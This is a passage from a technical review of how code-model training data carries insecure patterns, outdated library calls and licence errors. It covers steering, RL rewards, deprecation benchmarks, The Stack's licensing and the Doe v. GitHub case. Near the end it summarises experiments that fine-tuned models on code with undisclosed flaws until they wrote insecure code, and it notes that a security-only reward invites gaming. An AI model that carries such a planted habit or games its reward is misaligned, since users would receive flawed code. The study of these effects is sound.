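With the combined vectors, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points across the six models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 60.0% to 96.0%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained least, from 66.1% to 68.2%, while SafeCoder brought the same model to 79.3%. Correctness fell slightly or not at all. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B passed the functional tests slightly less often (84.2% instead of 87.8%), and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed them more often. But subtracting too much of the vulnerable vector reduced correctness.

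The main test had only 17 tasks, so one task is worth almost six points. Wang and colleagues also chose the factor of 1.5 because it gave the best average on those same tasks, which probably inflates the result a little. A separate test on 12 tasks with types of weakness missing from the training pairs is more convincing. All six models also improved on that test, by 2.0 to 39.1 points, so the method does more than correct the specific flaws in those pairs.

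### Rewards for secure code

Reinforcement learning can add a security check to the usual reward for working code. The simplest version uses an existing analyser. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot study, gives a program credit for passing tests and deducts some if the analyser Bandit finds serious problems. But its tasks come from programming competitions, where few programs need to defend against attacks.

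Wu, Du and colleagues argue that analysers are poor sources of rewards. Each covers a limited set of weaknesses, the more thorough ones are too slow for the thousands of programs in each round of training, and many need code that compiles. The researchers instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. It takes a program and a CWE as input and outputs whether the program has that weakness.

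SecCoderX uses requests that are likely to lead a model to make mistakes. To create them, the researchers took real vulnerable code, used a language model to generate descriptions of projects in which such code might appear, and then used it to write a realistic request for each. This produced 24,000 requests covering 24 weaknesses in five programming languages. The code model answers them, the judge checks each answer for the expected weakness, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

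A reward for security alone would encourage the model to write as little as possible. SecCoderX therefore compares each program with the one the original model wrote for the same request. It rewards a similar structure and penalises programs that are more than 30% shorter or more than 50% longer, which leaves room for the few extra lines that a security check usually needs. Without the reward for similar structure, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was 2.0 points safer, but its functionality was 5.6 points lower.

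The full method made the three models between 5.0 and 7.8 percentage points safer while reducing functionality by at most 1.4 points. These gains are real but modest, and even after training, the best of the three had an effective safety rate of only 35.8%. The judge used in training also makes many mistakes. Across four test sets, 59% of its alarms were correct and it caught 81% of the flaws. However, the final benchmarks used separate checks instead of this judge.

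Wu, Du and colleagues conclude that the models could already write secure code and only needed an incentive to do so. That fits the file-server experiments, in which GPT-4 could write the missing check when told exactly what to do. The conclusion also suggests that a developer may not need a flawless corpus, only one with enough safe examples for later training to build on. But the judge was trained on large collections of known vulnerabilities, so the models may have learned some of what they needed from it.

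A single reward for a whole program gives little information about which line was at fault. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) reward individual tokens instead, so that training can focus on the part that makes a program safe. They report substantially fewer vulnerabilities on several benchmarks.

### Models that have already been trained

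Repairing The Stack would help developers who train on it afterwards, but it would not change existing models. It would not fully protect new models either, because most of them start from the weights of an older model, as did the one that Improta and colleagues fine-tuned on cleaned data.

Researchers have tried to remove the influence of particular data from trained models, a process called unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that unlearning remains largely unexplored for code, and that most existing methods were made for ordinary text, such as private information or copyrighted books. Insecure code is hard to unlearn because nearly everything else in a vulnerable file may be worth keeping. A model that forgot the whole SQL example from earlier would lose the table lookup along with the injection flaw.

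Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. *SecureForge* (2026) automatically searches for a prompt that leads a trained model to write code with fewer vulnerabilities. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so it protects only the people whose code assistant uses it.

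## Outdated library calls

Correct code can become wrong within a few years, even if nobody edits it, because the libraries it depends on change. The functions that a library offers to other programs make up its API (application programming interface). When maintainers replace one of these functions and advise against using the old one, the old function is called a deprecated API. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, replaced `torch.gels` with `torch.lstsq` in August 2019 and replaced `torch.lstsq` with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021, so a program that followed the manual in 2020 was out of date a year later.

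An old call may be broken, discouraged or unsafe, depending on the library version and on why the maintainers replaced it:

| Case | Old call | Replacement | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | `import urllib2` in Python 3 | `urllib.request` | The program stops with an error |
| Discouraged | `torch.lstsq` in PyTorch 1.9 | `torch.linalg.lstsq` | It works, perhaps with a warning |
| Unsafe | MD5 for storing passwords | Argon2id or PBKDF2 | It works |
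| Unsafe | `yaml.load(text)` in PyYAML before version 5.1 | `yaml.safe_load(text)` | It works |

MD5 is so fast that an attacker who steals a password database can test enormous numbers of guesses, while the replacements are deliberately slow. The old `load` function in PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, could create any Python object that a file described, including one that runs a command. This is unsafe deserialisation, the most common security issue in the Semgrep scan of The Stack. The safer function, `safe_load`, creates only plain data such as text and numbers.

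Only the unsafe calls are security flaws. Broken and discouraged calls are maintenance problems, although a developer might get a broken call working by installing an older version of the library, which may have known vulnerabilities.

A new library version can also break a call that used to be unsafe. Since version 6.0, PyYAML has rejected `yaml.load(text)` unless the programmer also names a loader.

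### Why a corpus favours old calls

Public code accumulates over many years, and a new function starts with no examples. Suppose programmers publish 1,000 calls for some task every year and all use the same function for ten years. A replacement then comes out, and its share of new calls grows by 20 percentage points a year until everyone uses it.

| Year | Replacement's share of that year's code | Replacement's share of the whole corpus |
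|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 20% | 2% |
| 12 | 40% | 5% |
| 13 | 60% | 9% |
| 14 | 80% | 14% |
| 15 | 100% | 20% |
| 24 | 100% | 50% |

The replacement becomes more common than the old function in new code in year 13, but it doesn't become as common in the corpus until year 24. A model that learned the corpus proportions of year 14 exactly, and chose between the two functions in a single token at a temperature of 0.5, would use the replacement only about 3% of the time.

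The example leaves out two things that would raise the replacement's share. The amount of public code grows, and if it grew by 30% a year, the replacement would have 38% of the corpus in year 14. Programmers also update some of their old code. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025), a paper on correcting deprecated calls in models, cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. Updating that share of the old calls in the example would raise the replacement from 14% to 33%, still a minority.

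### The first large test

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, ran the first large test of deprecated calls in code completion. They collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement from the documentation of eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas, TensorFlow and PyTorch. They then searched public repositories for code that used either function and cut it off just before the call, which gave 28,125 prompts. Seven models, ranging from a 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen to GPT-3.5, wrote the next line.

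| Code before the call | Share of deprecated calls |
|---|---|
| From a function that used the deprecated call | 70–90% |
| From a function that used the replacement | 9–18% |
| All prompts | 25–37% |

These are shares of the completions that used one function or the other, which were only 9–23% of the total. In the rest, the model called something else, and the study did not assess whether those calls would have worked.

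The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from old code. If half had come from old code, the rate for the largest CodeGen model would have been about 48% instead of 34%.

The surrounding code mattered far more here than in the earlier experiment with C functions, where one vulnerable example in the prompt had little effect. One likely reason is that old calls tend to appear alongside other code of the same period. Wang, Huang and colleagues compared the variable and function names around the old and new calls and found little overlap. Memorisation may also have contributed, since the prompts came from public repositories and the models' training data may well have included some of the same functions.

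The share of deprecated calls was generally around 20% or lower for NumPy and scikit-learn, but 50–70% for PyTorch. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out that PyTorch had moved many functions to a new package without changing how programmers use them, so the surrounding code contains few clues about which name is current.

The researchers could not inspect the training data of models such as GPT-3.5, so they used their own search results as a stand-in. They found 9,022 functions with deprecated calls and 19,103 with replacements. Old calls are still common in public code, but these counts are a rough guide to what the models trained on, because the search took place after training, when the replacements had had more time to spread. The totals also combine libraries with very different ratios, from about five replacements per deprecated call in NumPy to fewer than one in Transformers, a library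 for language models.

Unlike in the worked example, the replacements were in the majority overall, so the age effect doesn't hold for every function. The seven models included StarCoder2-3B, whose training files are public, but the researchers did not report how often each call appears in them.

### Newer models and documentation

More recent models do much better, though they still have trouble with functions that change. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. The models had to fill in missing calls, identify functions from descriptions and recall their parameters. GPT-5.4 came first overall, averaging 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on those that maintainers had added, removed or altered.

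Scores on the changing functions fell towards the newest releases, while those on stable functions stayed about level, as expected from the age effect. The researchers found that closeness to a model's training cutoff did not explain the fall.

Telling a model which library version to use did not help. A description of the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but some of that gain may be unrelated to versions, because the description also shows what the programmer wanted to do.

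Documentation helps more clearly when it covers the change itself. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 library changes. They chose older models whose training had ended before the changes. With a short description of the change, the models used the recommended replacement for a deprecated function 59% of the time on average. Adding the full documentation raised this to 95%.

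Programs that used the right function did not always work. Across all types of change, 43% of the programs in which models tried to follow the update ran successfully when the models had the short description, and 66% did when they had the documentation. Asking the models to reason through the task and check their own code added another 11 points.

### Agents that can run their code

An agent can look up documentation, run its program and try again if it fails. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 328 Python problems, each for a specific library version. The leading models of the time solved 48–51% without help. Supplying documentation added up to about 10 percentage points, and showing a model the error from a failed test usually added 10 to 20.

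Running the code generally helped agents that could already search the web. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 42% to 55% with one search tool, and GPT-4o improved from 25% to 50% with another. But Gemini 1.5 Pro got slightly worse with one of its three search tools. Claude Code, which could also search and run commands, solved 49% of the problems, the same as its underlying model did alone. These systems are now old, and current agents may be much better at using their tools.

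Cipollone and colleagues argue that an agent consults the documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar function that still runs gives it no sign of one. They did not test agents, so this is not a measured result.

### Which outdated calls the tools correct

Broken calls are the easiest to correct because the error message usually includes the missing function's name. Discouraged calls are less certain to be corrected. The library may print a warning, but an agent that is only trying to pass its tests can ignore it.

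A library update can also change what a function returns without causing an error. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied such changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. For example, a program that used to print `Priority.HIGH` might print `3` after an update. The researchers assembled possible repairs from a set of code fragments and ran them. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input, chosen from the release notes to trigger the changed behavior, cut this to 6.5%.

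The extra input was less effective at catching wrong programs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model. Of the wrong programs that ran without errors, 71% went undetected with typical inputs, and 48% still went undetected with the extra input. These percentages are uncertain because the model wrote few wrong programs.

Even a good test that compares a program's output before and after an update would normally miss an unsafe call. Chen and colleagues treated the old output as correct, which makes sense for catching results that an update changed by accident. But code that stores passwords with MD5 gives the same output as before, so it would pass.

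Current models still write many calls that work but are unsafe. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026), a study of Java's security functions, 94% of GPT-5.5's programs were valid, but 37% of those misused a security function. For Llama 3.3 70B, the misuse rate was 59%. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that ChatGPT's C code often used functions that can write past the end of a block of memory, even though safer alternatives usually exist. Not all of these calls are outdated, but whether they are or not, running the program would not reveal the problem.

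Models seem to have learned some well-known replacements. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found no use of MD5 in 567 programs from seven older tools. Many of the tools hashed passwords with SHA-256 instead, which is stronger than MD5 in other respects but, like MD5, too fast for this purpose.

A list of known replacements can catch outdated calls that produce no error. Wang, Huang and colleagues tried a method that finds a deprecated call in a model's output, replaces it with the current function and has the model rewrite the arguments. It corrected more than 85% of the deprecated calls from the open models. The same approach should work for unsafe calls if someone adds them to the list.

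*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) argues that this takes extra time and leaves the outdated knowledge in the model. It instead evaluates ways to train models to forget deprecated calls, and reports that one existing method gave the best balance between forgetting them, using the replacements and preserving other abilities. But libraries keep changing, so developers would have to repeat the training.

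### Whether different models make the same outdated choices

No published study appears to have measured whether different models choose the same deprecated calls on the same tasks. Wang, Huang and colleagues had suitable data, since all seven models completed the same prompts, but they compared average rates instead of individual answers. The models tended to do well or badly on the same libraries, which is weak evidence that they share outdated choices.

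The closest measurement concerns library versions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside each library. The models often gave the same version. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages that has more than 50 releases, 75% of the version numbers given were 2.31.0. For NumPy, 43% were 1.24.3.

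The chosen versions were also old. Their median release date was 9 to 31 months before the training cutoff, depending on the model. Both extremes rely on cutoff dates that the researchers obtained by asking the models. For GPT-5.4, the gap was about 16 months.

At least nine of the ten models chose `requests` 2.31.0, Flask 2.3.3 and Django REST framework 3.14.0, all of which have known vulnerabilities. Three models also repeatedly gave a nonexistent version of the image library OpenCV, apparently because they left off the last part of the version number.

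Django 6.0.1 tops the paper's list of shared vulnerable versions, with 400 recorded appearances across all ten models. But when a model gave no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026. This probably explains the Django result, since GPT-5.4 never named a release from after its August 2025 cutoff. The older versions of `requests`, Flask and Django REST framework can't have come from this step.

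Telling the models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities made little difference. With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that included a vulnerable version fell from 46% to 44%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 51% to 55%. Giving the models a list of safer versions reduced the share to 11% for GPT-5.4 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

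## Licence errors carried with the code

Licence errors spread through copied files, as old vulnerabilities do, but testing the code cannot reveal them. Whether a programmer may reuse a function depends on who wrote it and what its licence permits, and files often lose this information when they are copied.

### What each kind of licence allows

Copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it. A licence is the owner's permission for others to use the code, usually with conditions.

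| Licence | Examples | Main condition for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the author's name and the licence text |
| Weak copyleft | LGPL | Keep the licensed part under its own terms; the rest of the program can be proprietary |
| Copyleft, or restrictive | GPL, AGPL | Distribute derived programs under the same terms |
| None | | No permission given |

The GPL's condition applies when someone distributes copies of a program, and the AGPL extends it to software offered over a network, as *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (2026) explains. A company that sells a product containing GPL code must therefore release the combined source code under the GPL.

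If a repository has no licence, anyone can read the code, but the owner has not given permission to reuse it. Jahanshahi and Mockus describe the legal default as "all rights reserved", which applies to the many files in The Stack v2 that have no licence. Public-domain code is different because its authors have given up their rights.

Courts enforce these terms. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a US case in which the court held that breaking an open-source licence's terms can be copyright infringement. A company had put model-railway software into a commercial product without following its licence.

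### How copying hides the original terms

Suppose a programmer publishes a project under the GPL. The licence text is in a `LICENSE` file in the main folder, and the source files don't mention it. Someone else copies one of them, `dates.py`, into a calendar project whose own `LICENSE` file contains the MIT licence. The two copies are identical, so they have the same git hash, but a visitor to the calendar project would think the MIT licence covers `dates.py` too. The calendar's owner had no right to offer `dates.py` on those terms, and a company that relies on them could still infringe the original author's copyright.

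The first version of The Stack would have accepted this file, because Kocetkov and colleagues kept any file that appeared in at least one repository with a permissive licence. This rule saved permissive files copied into GPL projects, but they acknowledged that it could also let in restricted files wrongly copied into permissively licensed projects. Version 2 searches individual files for licence texts, which helps only if the copied file contains one.

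Jahanshahi and colleagues used World of Code to find pairs of projects in which one had copied files from the other. Of the 212 million pairs that shared at least ten files, 82 million (39%) had a combination of licences that carried a high risk of breaking the original terms. In 35 million of those 82 million pairs, the search found no licence in either project. Some of these pairs may be harmless, because the search looked for separate licence files and could miss terms stated in a README or in the code.

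Companies often check licences by reviewing the libraries a project declares. This would miss nearly all the copying. In a sample of about 57,000 pairs, only 2.4% had a declared dependency that would have revealed the connection.

### Restricted files in The Stack v2

Jahanshahi and Mockus checked how often The Stack v2 names the wrong source for a file. For each blob that appeared in several projects, they compared the project named in the corpus with the one that committed the blob first, according to World of Code.

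| | Full set | Small set |
|---|---|---|
| All blobs | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Blobs reused across projects | 90.3 million | 9.8 million |
| Reused blobs whose earliest project is not the one named | 60.9 million (67.4%) | 6.1 million (61.8%) |
| Of these, blobs whose earliest project has a restrictive licence | 2.89 million | 286,000 |
| Restricted blobs as a share of the whole set | 0.5% | 0.3% |

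(A summary in the paper gives 64.41% instead of 67.41% for the full set, but the counts support the higher figure.)

Attributing a file to the wrong project does not always get its licence wrong. In 63% of the mismatches in the full set, both projects had a permissive licence or neither had a licence. In another 9.3 million cases, the corpus recorded no licence although the earliest project had a permissive one, so the file looked riskier than it was.

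Of the 2.89 million restricted blobs, the corpus lists 1.87 million as having no licence and 1.02 million as permissive. The second group is more troublesome, because even a developer who used only the permissive part would keep those files. Another 10.3 million blobs are labelled permissive although their earliest project had no licence. Whoever added the permissive licence may have had no right to do so.

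These counts depend on the assumption that a file has the same licence as the earliest project that contained it. Jahanshahi and Mockus acknowledge that this is not always true, since a GPL project can contain a file with its own MIT licence. Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study which found that the main licence did not reflect all the licences inside about half the GitHub projects examined. An author can also legally publish the same file in two projects on different terms. Both situations would make the estimate of 2.89 million too high.

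But the search can also miss restricted files because it matches only exact copies. If a programmer deletes the licence notice at the top of a file, the file's hash changes and the search no longer matches it to the original. Nobody seems to have measured how large either error is.

According to *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025), Katzy and colleagues found licence inconsistencies in every training dataset they examined, even though the datasets' makers had selected code by its repository's licence. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* adds that licence detectors produce both false positives and false negatives, and that nobody has a good solution for near-identical files with different licences.

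### How often models reproduce licensed code

Early users of GitHub Copilot showed that a model can reproduce code from its training corpus, although it may never reproduce a particular GPL file in that corpus. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) describes cases in which Copilot copied copyrighted code verbatim without the required attribution, and others in which it gave the wrong author and licence.

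*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers took 7,347 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular projects under copyleft licences. They gave the model each method's first line and description, and asked it five times to write the rest. The plagiarism detector JPlag scored each answer from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original. After inspecting examples, the researchers treated scores above 0.7 as suspicious.

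| What the model received | Methods with a suspicious average score | Methods with at least one suspicious answer |
|---|---|---|
| First line and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

Most answers generated from only the first line and description had nothing measurable in common with the original. Adding the rest of the class made close matches about six times as common. Colombo and colleagues warn that a programmer who accepts some copied code may therefore receive more of it. A separate test used methods that had produced close matches when the researchers supplied the whole class. Supplying only the class's simple functions for reading and setting values roughly doubled the share of close matches compared with the description alone.

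Memorisation is a likely cause, but the rest of the class also shows the model which variables and helper functions are available, which leaves fewer sensible ways to write the missing method. The researchers did not run the same test on code written after the model's training, which could have distinguished between the two explanations.

A close match also doesn't identify which copy the model learned from. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a method almost identical to a copyleft original, including the printed message "Too chaotic". The method solves a well-known exercise from the programming site HackerRank, and the exercise specifies that message. Many people have published solutions, so the model could easily have learned the method from code with a different licence or no licence.

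Lowering the temperature from the default of 1 to 0 had little effect. The share of methods with at least one suspicious answer fell from 3.35% to 2.05%, but five answers at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so there are fewer chances of a close match. The share with a suspicious average score rose slightly, to 1.89%. Raising the temperature to 2 helped more. Among methods that had already produced close matches, the number with at least one suspicious answer fell from 156 to 132. But the researchers caution that lower temperatures tend to produce better code. They also told the model not to copy any known implementation, and concluded that it showed no awareness of the problem.

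*CodeIPPrompt*, an earlier test, found much more reproduction. Colombo and colleagues report its rate as above 50% for functions whose first lines were in the training data. Its prompts came from a database of licensed code and were designed to make models reproduce that code, so the result is better evidence of what models can reproduce than of what they usually write. *CodeIPPrompt* attributes the reproduction to the large amount of restricted code in training corpora, some included by developers on purpose and some let in by inconsistent licensing.

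Both tests used old models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for the leading models of 2026. There is also little recent evidence on whether models name the right licence. Several leading models from 2024 could usually name it when they reproduced permissively licensed code, but almost never when they reproduced copyleft code. However, the test included only a few copyleft cases.

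Users can look for the source themselves. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes an extension for Copilot that searches the web for code similar to the model's answer and reports its licence. The extension works even if the training data is secret, but it can only suggest a likely origin.

### Rewritten code that no longer looks copied

A low similarity score does not prove that code is independent. In March 2026, the maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it in about five working days. The licence changed from the LGPL to the MIT licence with the new version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this the first high-profile case of its kind, and the legal position is still unsettled.

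The established way to replace copyleft code is a clean room. One team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never read the original code writes the new version. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence* points out that a coding agent removes this separation, because it can read the original while it writes the replacement.

Shared training data makes a clean room harder to arrange. Even if a developer blocks the agent's access to the original code, the model may have trained on it. Switching to another company's model may not help if both trained on code from GitHub.

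### The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot

The main court case about training on public code is *Doe v. GitHub*, which a group of anonymous programmers filed in 2022 against GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI. They allege that Copilot and OpenAI's Codex sometimes reproduce their code without the authors' names, copyright notices or licence terms. Section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids removing or altering such information.

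On 16 September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected this claim. Miller (2026) reasons in the court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so it removes nothing from an existing copy. The programmers had argued in *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025) that the companies intentionally stripped the information from licensed code and then distributed copies without it. They also argued that the companies had broken the law when preparing the training data, but the court declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly preserved it.

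The court did find that the programmers had the right to sue, because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury.

The court decided only what counts as removing copyright information, so the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that had supported the companies in court, overstated the ruling when it announced that it "saves AI training". CCIA's own *Doe v. Github* (2026) says that the decision is not a blanket defence for AI-generated code, and that similarity between two programs can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. The appeal did not cover two breach-of-contract claims, which appear to be still undecided.

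Outside the industry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also welcomed the ruling in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026). It had argued that the programmers were trying to expand a narrow rule into a new source of liability.

No court appears to have decided whether training on public code without permission infringes copyright. The closest US rulings concern books. In one, a federal judge held that Meta's training on copyrighted books was fair use, an exception that allows some uses without permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the book authors have asked to appeal, noting that courts have already disagreed.

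### Whether training itself needs permission

Model developers generally rely on fair use. Some programmers argue instead that a model is a derivative work of its training code, so the model and its output must follow the licences. As Kocetkov and colleagues explain, supporters of copyleft have pressed this argument hardest, but the lawyer Matthew Butterick has also made it for permissive licences. Butterick now represents the programmers suing in *Doe v. GitHub*.

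Even if BigCode's filter left only permissively licensed code in The Stack, attribution would remain a problem. The MIT licence is permissive but still requires attribution, and a model does not normally name the people who wrote its training files.

An insecure pattern usually has to make up a good share of the examples for a task before it changes what a model writes. But a single GPL file with the wrong licence label raises the question of whether training requires permission, and this affects every model trained on the file, even if none ever reproduces a line. If permission is required, every developer who trained on the file without following its terms has a legal problem. Otherwise, the file matters only when a model's output is too close to it.

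Developers who rely on fair use have a strong common-mode dependence, since one ruling could affect many of them at once. But fair use depends on the facts of each case, such as how a company obtained and used its data, so the outcome could still differ between developers.

Deleting files also works better for licence problems than for security flaws, because vulnerable examples that a filter misses can keep a flaw common. If a developer removes every copy of a GPL file before training, there is no licensing question about that file for the new model.

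### What the EU requires developers to publish

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older models. They must also have a policy for following EU copyright law, including authors' right to exclude their work from automated data mining.

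The official template for the summary covers the names of large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not a list of files. A company can therefore name The Stack or GitHub without disclosing whether it trained on a particular repository. The summaries should still make it easier to see which models share a corpus.

### Opting out after others have copied the code

In the opt-out process that Kocetkov and colleagues describe, a programmer proves ownership of a GitHub account, and BigCode removes that account's public repositories from the next release. BigCode also keeps a record of the request so that the code stays out of later versions.

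Opting out does not cover copies in other people's repositories. In the earlier example, the developer who wrote `dates.py` could opt out and the file would stay in the corpus under the calendar project's name. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that The Stack v2 lists a project other than the earliest for about 10% of all blobs in the full set and 7% in the small one, which gives a rough idea of how common this might be. In some of these cases the same person may own both projects, and an opt-out would then cover both.

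An opt-out also comes too late for existing models and for datasets that already include code from The Stack, although BigCode asks users of The Stack to switch to the latest version.

Removing files by git hash would work better, because BigCode could delete every exact copy, whichever repository it came from. To find edited copies, BigCode would need the kind of similarity search used to find near-duplicates. It would also have to confirm that the requester wrote the file, and the project named in the corpus is often the wrong place to check this.

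## Training code written by other models

Models also learn from code written by other models. Developers often fine-tune a new model on an older model's answers, and programmers publish AI-written code on GitHub, where the next crawl for training data can collect it. An insecure pattern could pass from one model to another in either way, even if the second model's developer had carefully cleaned the human-written training data.

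### How model-written instruction sets are made

Writing thousands of programming tasks and answers by hand is slow and expensive, so in 2023 several teams had models write them instead. Many followed the method of Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), a general-purpose project. Its team showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 requests and answers written by people, and had the model write more, which produced 52,000 examples.

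Chaudhary's *Code Alpaca* (2023) adapted the method to programming by changing the prompt and starting from 21 programming tasks. Text-davinci-003 wrote the answers to 20,000 different requests, and the set cost less than $200 to generate.

Evol-Instruct makes existing tasks harder. In *WizardCoder*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite tasks from Code Alpaca using one of five instructions, such as adding a requirement, demanding a faster program, or including some wrong code to mislead the solver. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote the answers. After each round, the team combined the new examples with all the earlier ones, fine-tuned a model on them and tested it on separate problems, stopping when its performance fell. Fine-tuning StarCoder this way raised the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 34% to 57%, which helps explain why the method became popular.

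OSS-Instruct, also from 2023, starts from random snippets of real code, each 1 to 15 lines long, taken from files in a filtered version of The Stack. GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to write a programming problem inspired by each snippet, along with a solution. Duplicates and problems that resembled common benchmarks were then removed.

| Instruction set | Starting material | Model that wrote the answers | Examples |
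|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | 21 programming tasks | text-davinci-003 | 20,000 |
| Evol-Instruct | Code Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 78,000 |
| OSS-Instruct | Snippets from The Stack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 75,000 |

These sets can pass on flaws in several ways. Luo and colleagues kept the original Code Alpaca examples in their training data, so a bad answer from text-davinci-003 could affect their models too. OSS-Instruct can draw on public code twice, through the snippet and any public code GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from. If the developer then fine-tunes a model such as StarCoder, that model has already been trained on public code from The Stack.

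If a snippet contains the start of an SQL query built by joining strings, GPT-3.5 Turbo might invent an exercise about looking up customers and either join the strings again in its solution or use placeholders. In the earlier experiment with C functions, a single vulnerable example in the prompt made little difference to what models wrote, so the snippet may affect the exercise's topic more than the security of its solution.

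More recent datasets are much larger. Nvidia's OpenCodeReasoning (2025) contains about 735,000 Python answers written by DeepSeek-R1, and its OpenCodeInstruct (2025) has about 5 million examples. Projects also reuse each other's model-written code, as OctoLong did with CraneCode.

### How secure the answers are

None of the three methods from 2023 includes a security check, and nobody appears to have published a security scan of the resulting sets.

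The closest measurement is in *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024), which tested a code model on the programming requests in Infinity-Instruct, a large general instruction set. A static analyser flagged the model's answers to only about 0.7% of the requests. This figure does not cover the answers stored in the set.

The rate is low largely because few of the requests involve anything an attacker could exploit. Cross-site scripting (CWE-79), for example, lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, so it can only arise in a task that involves a web page. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the requests around particular weaknesses, the new requests produced about 25 times as much vulnerable code. As with pretraining corpora, the share of insecure answers among the database or web tasks in a set would be more useful than the overall rate.

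Ordinary instruction-tuning datasets don't seem to change security much overall. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* found that models tuned on them wrote insecure code about as often as pretrained models. OctoCoder, one of the models tested, was trained on commits from public repositories and still often wrote insecure code, so the problem is not limited to models trained on model-written answers.

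### A small set can change a model's code

A few thousand examples can make a model's code much less secure if all of them are insecure. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests of the same kind. Claude, a model from a different company, had written the original insecure answers, so the experiment also directly shows that insecure coding can pass between model families.

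Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same kind of data. In some runs, they added an instruction telling the model to be malicious to every training example. The model still wrote insecure code when tested without this instruction.

These experiments show what is possible, but not what happens with ordinary instruction datasets. Every answer in the experimental dataset was insecure, whereas an ordinary dataset mixes safe and unsafe answers with a lot of code unrelated to security. The test requests also resembled the training requests, which makes a learned habit more likely to appear.

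A small amount of security data can also make a model's code more secure. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* mixed ordinary instruction data with a security dataset a fifth or a twelfth as large. Across 60 test scenarios, the share of secure programs rose from about 60% to about 90%, although later tests of the same method gave conflicting results.

Even a small instruction dataset can affect the code a model writes. Developers train on it deliberately and late in the process, so flaws in its answers are not diluted by billions of pretraining files in the same stage.

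### How much new code AI writes

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, made the best-known estimate of how much AI-written code reaches GitHub. They trained a classifier on human and AI versions of the same tasks. The human versions were Python functions from 2018, before capable code models existed, along with some from newer test sets. To produce the AI versions, they had one language model describe each function in English and another write a new function from the description.

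The classifier's ROC AUC was 0.964, which means it would score a random AI-written function higher than a random human-written one about 96% of the time.

The final estimate also corrects for the classifier's mistakes:

AI share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of AI-written functions and 10% of human-written ones, and it flags 33% of all new functions. The estimated AI share is (33 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 29%. This estimate is reliable only if the classifier's error rates are the same on new code. If human coding style had changed since the test data was written, and the classifier now flagged 15% of human-written functions, the AI share would be 24%.

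The 2026 version of *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and puts the US share at 29%. The often-quoted figure of about 30% fits only the US. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, an article from the researchers' institute, gives these shares as of early 2025:

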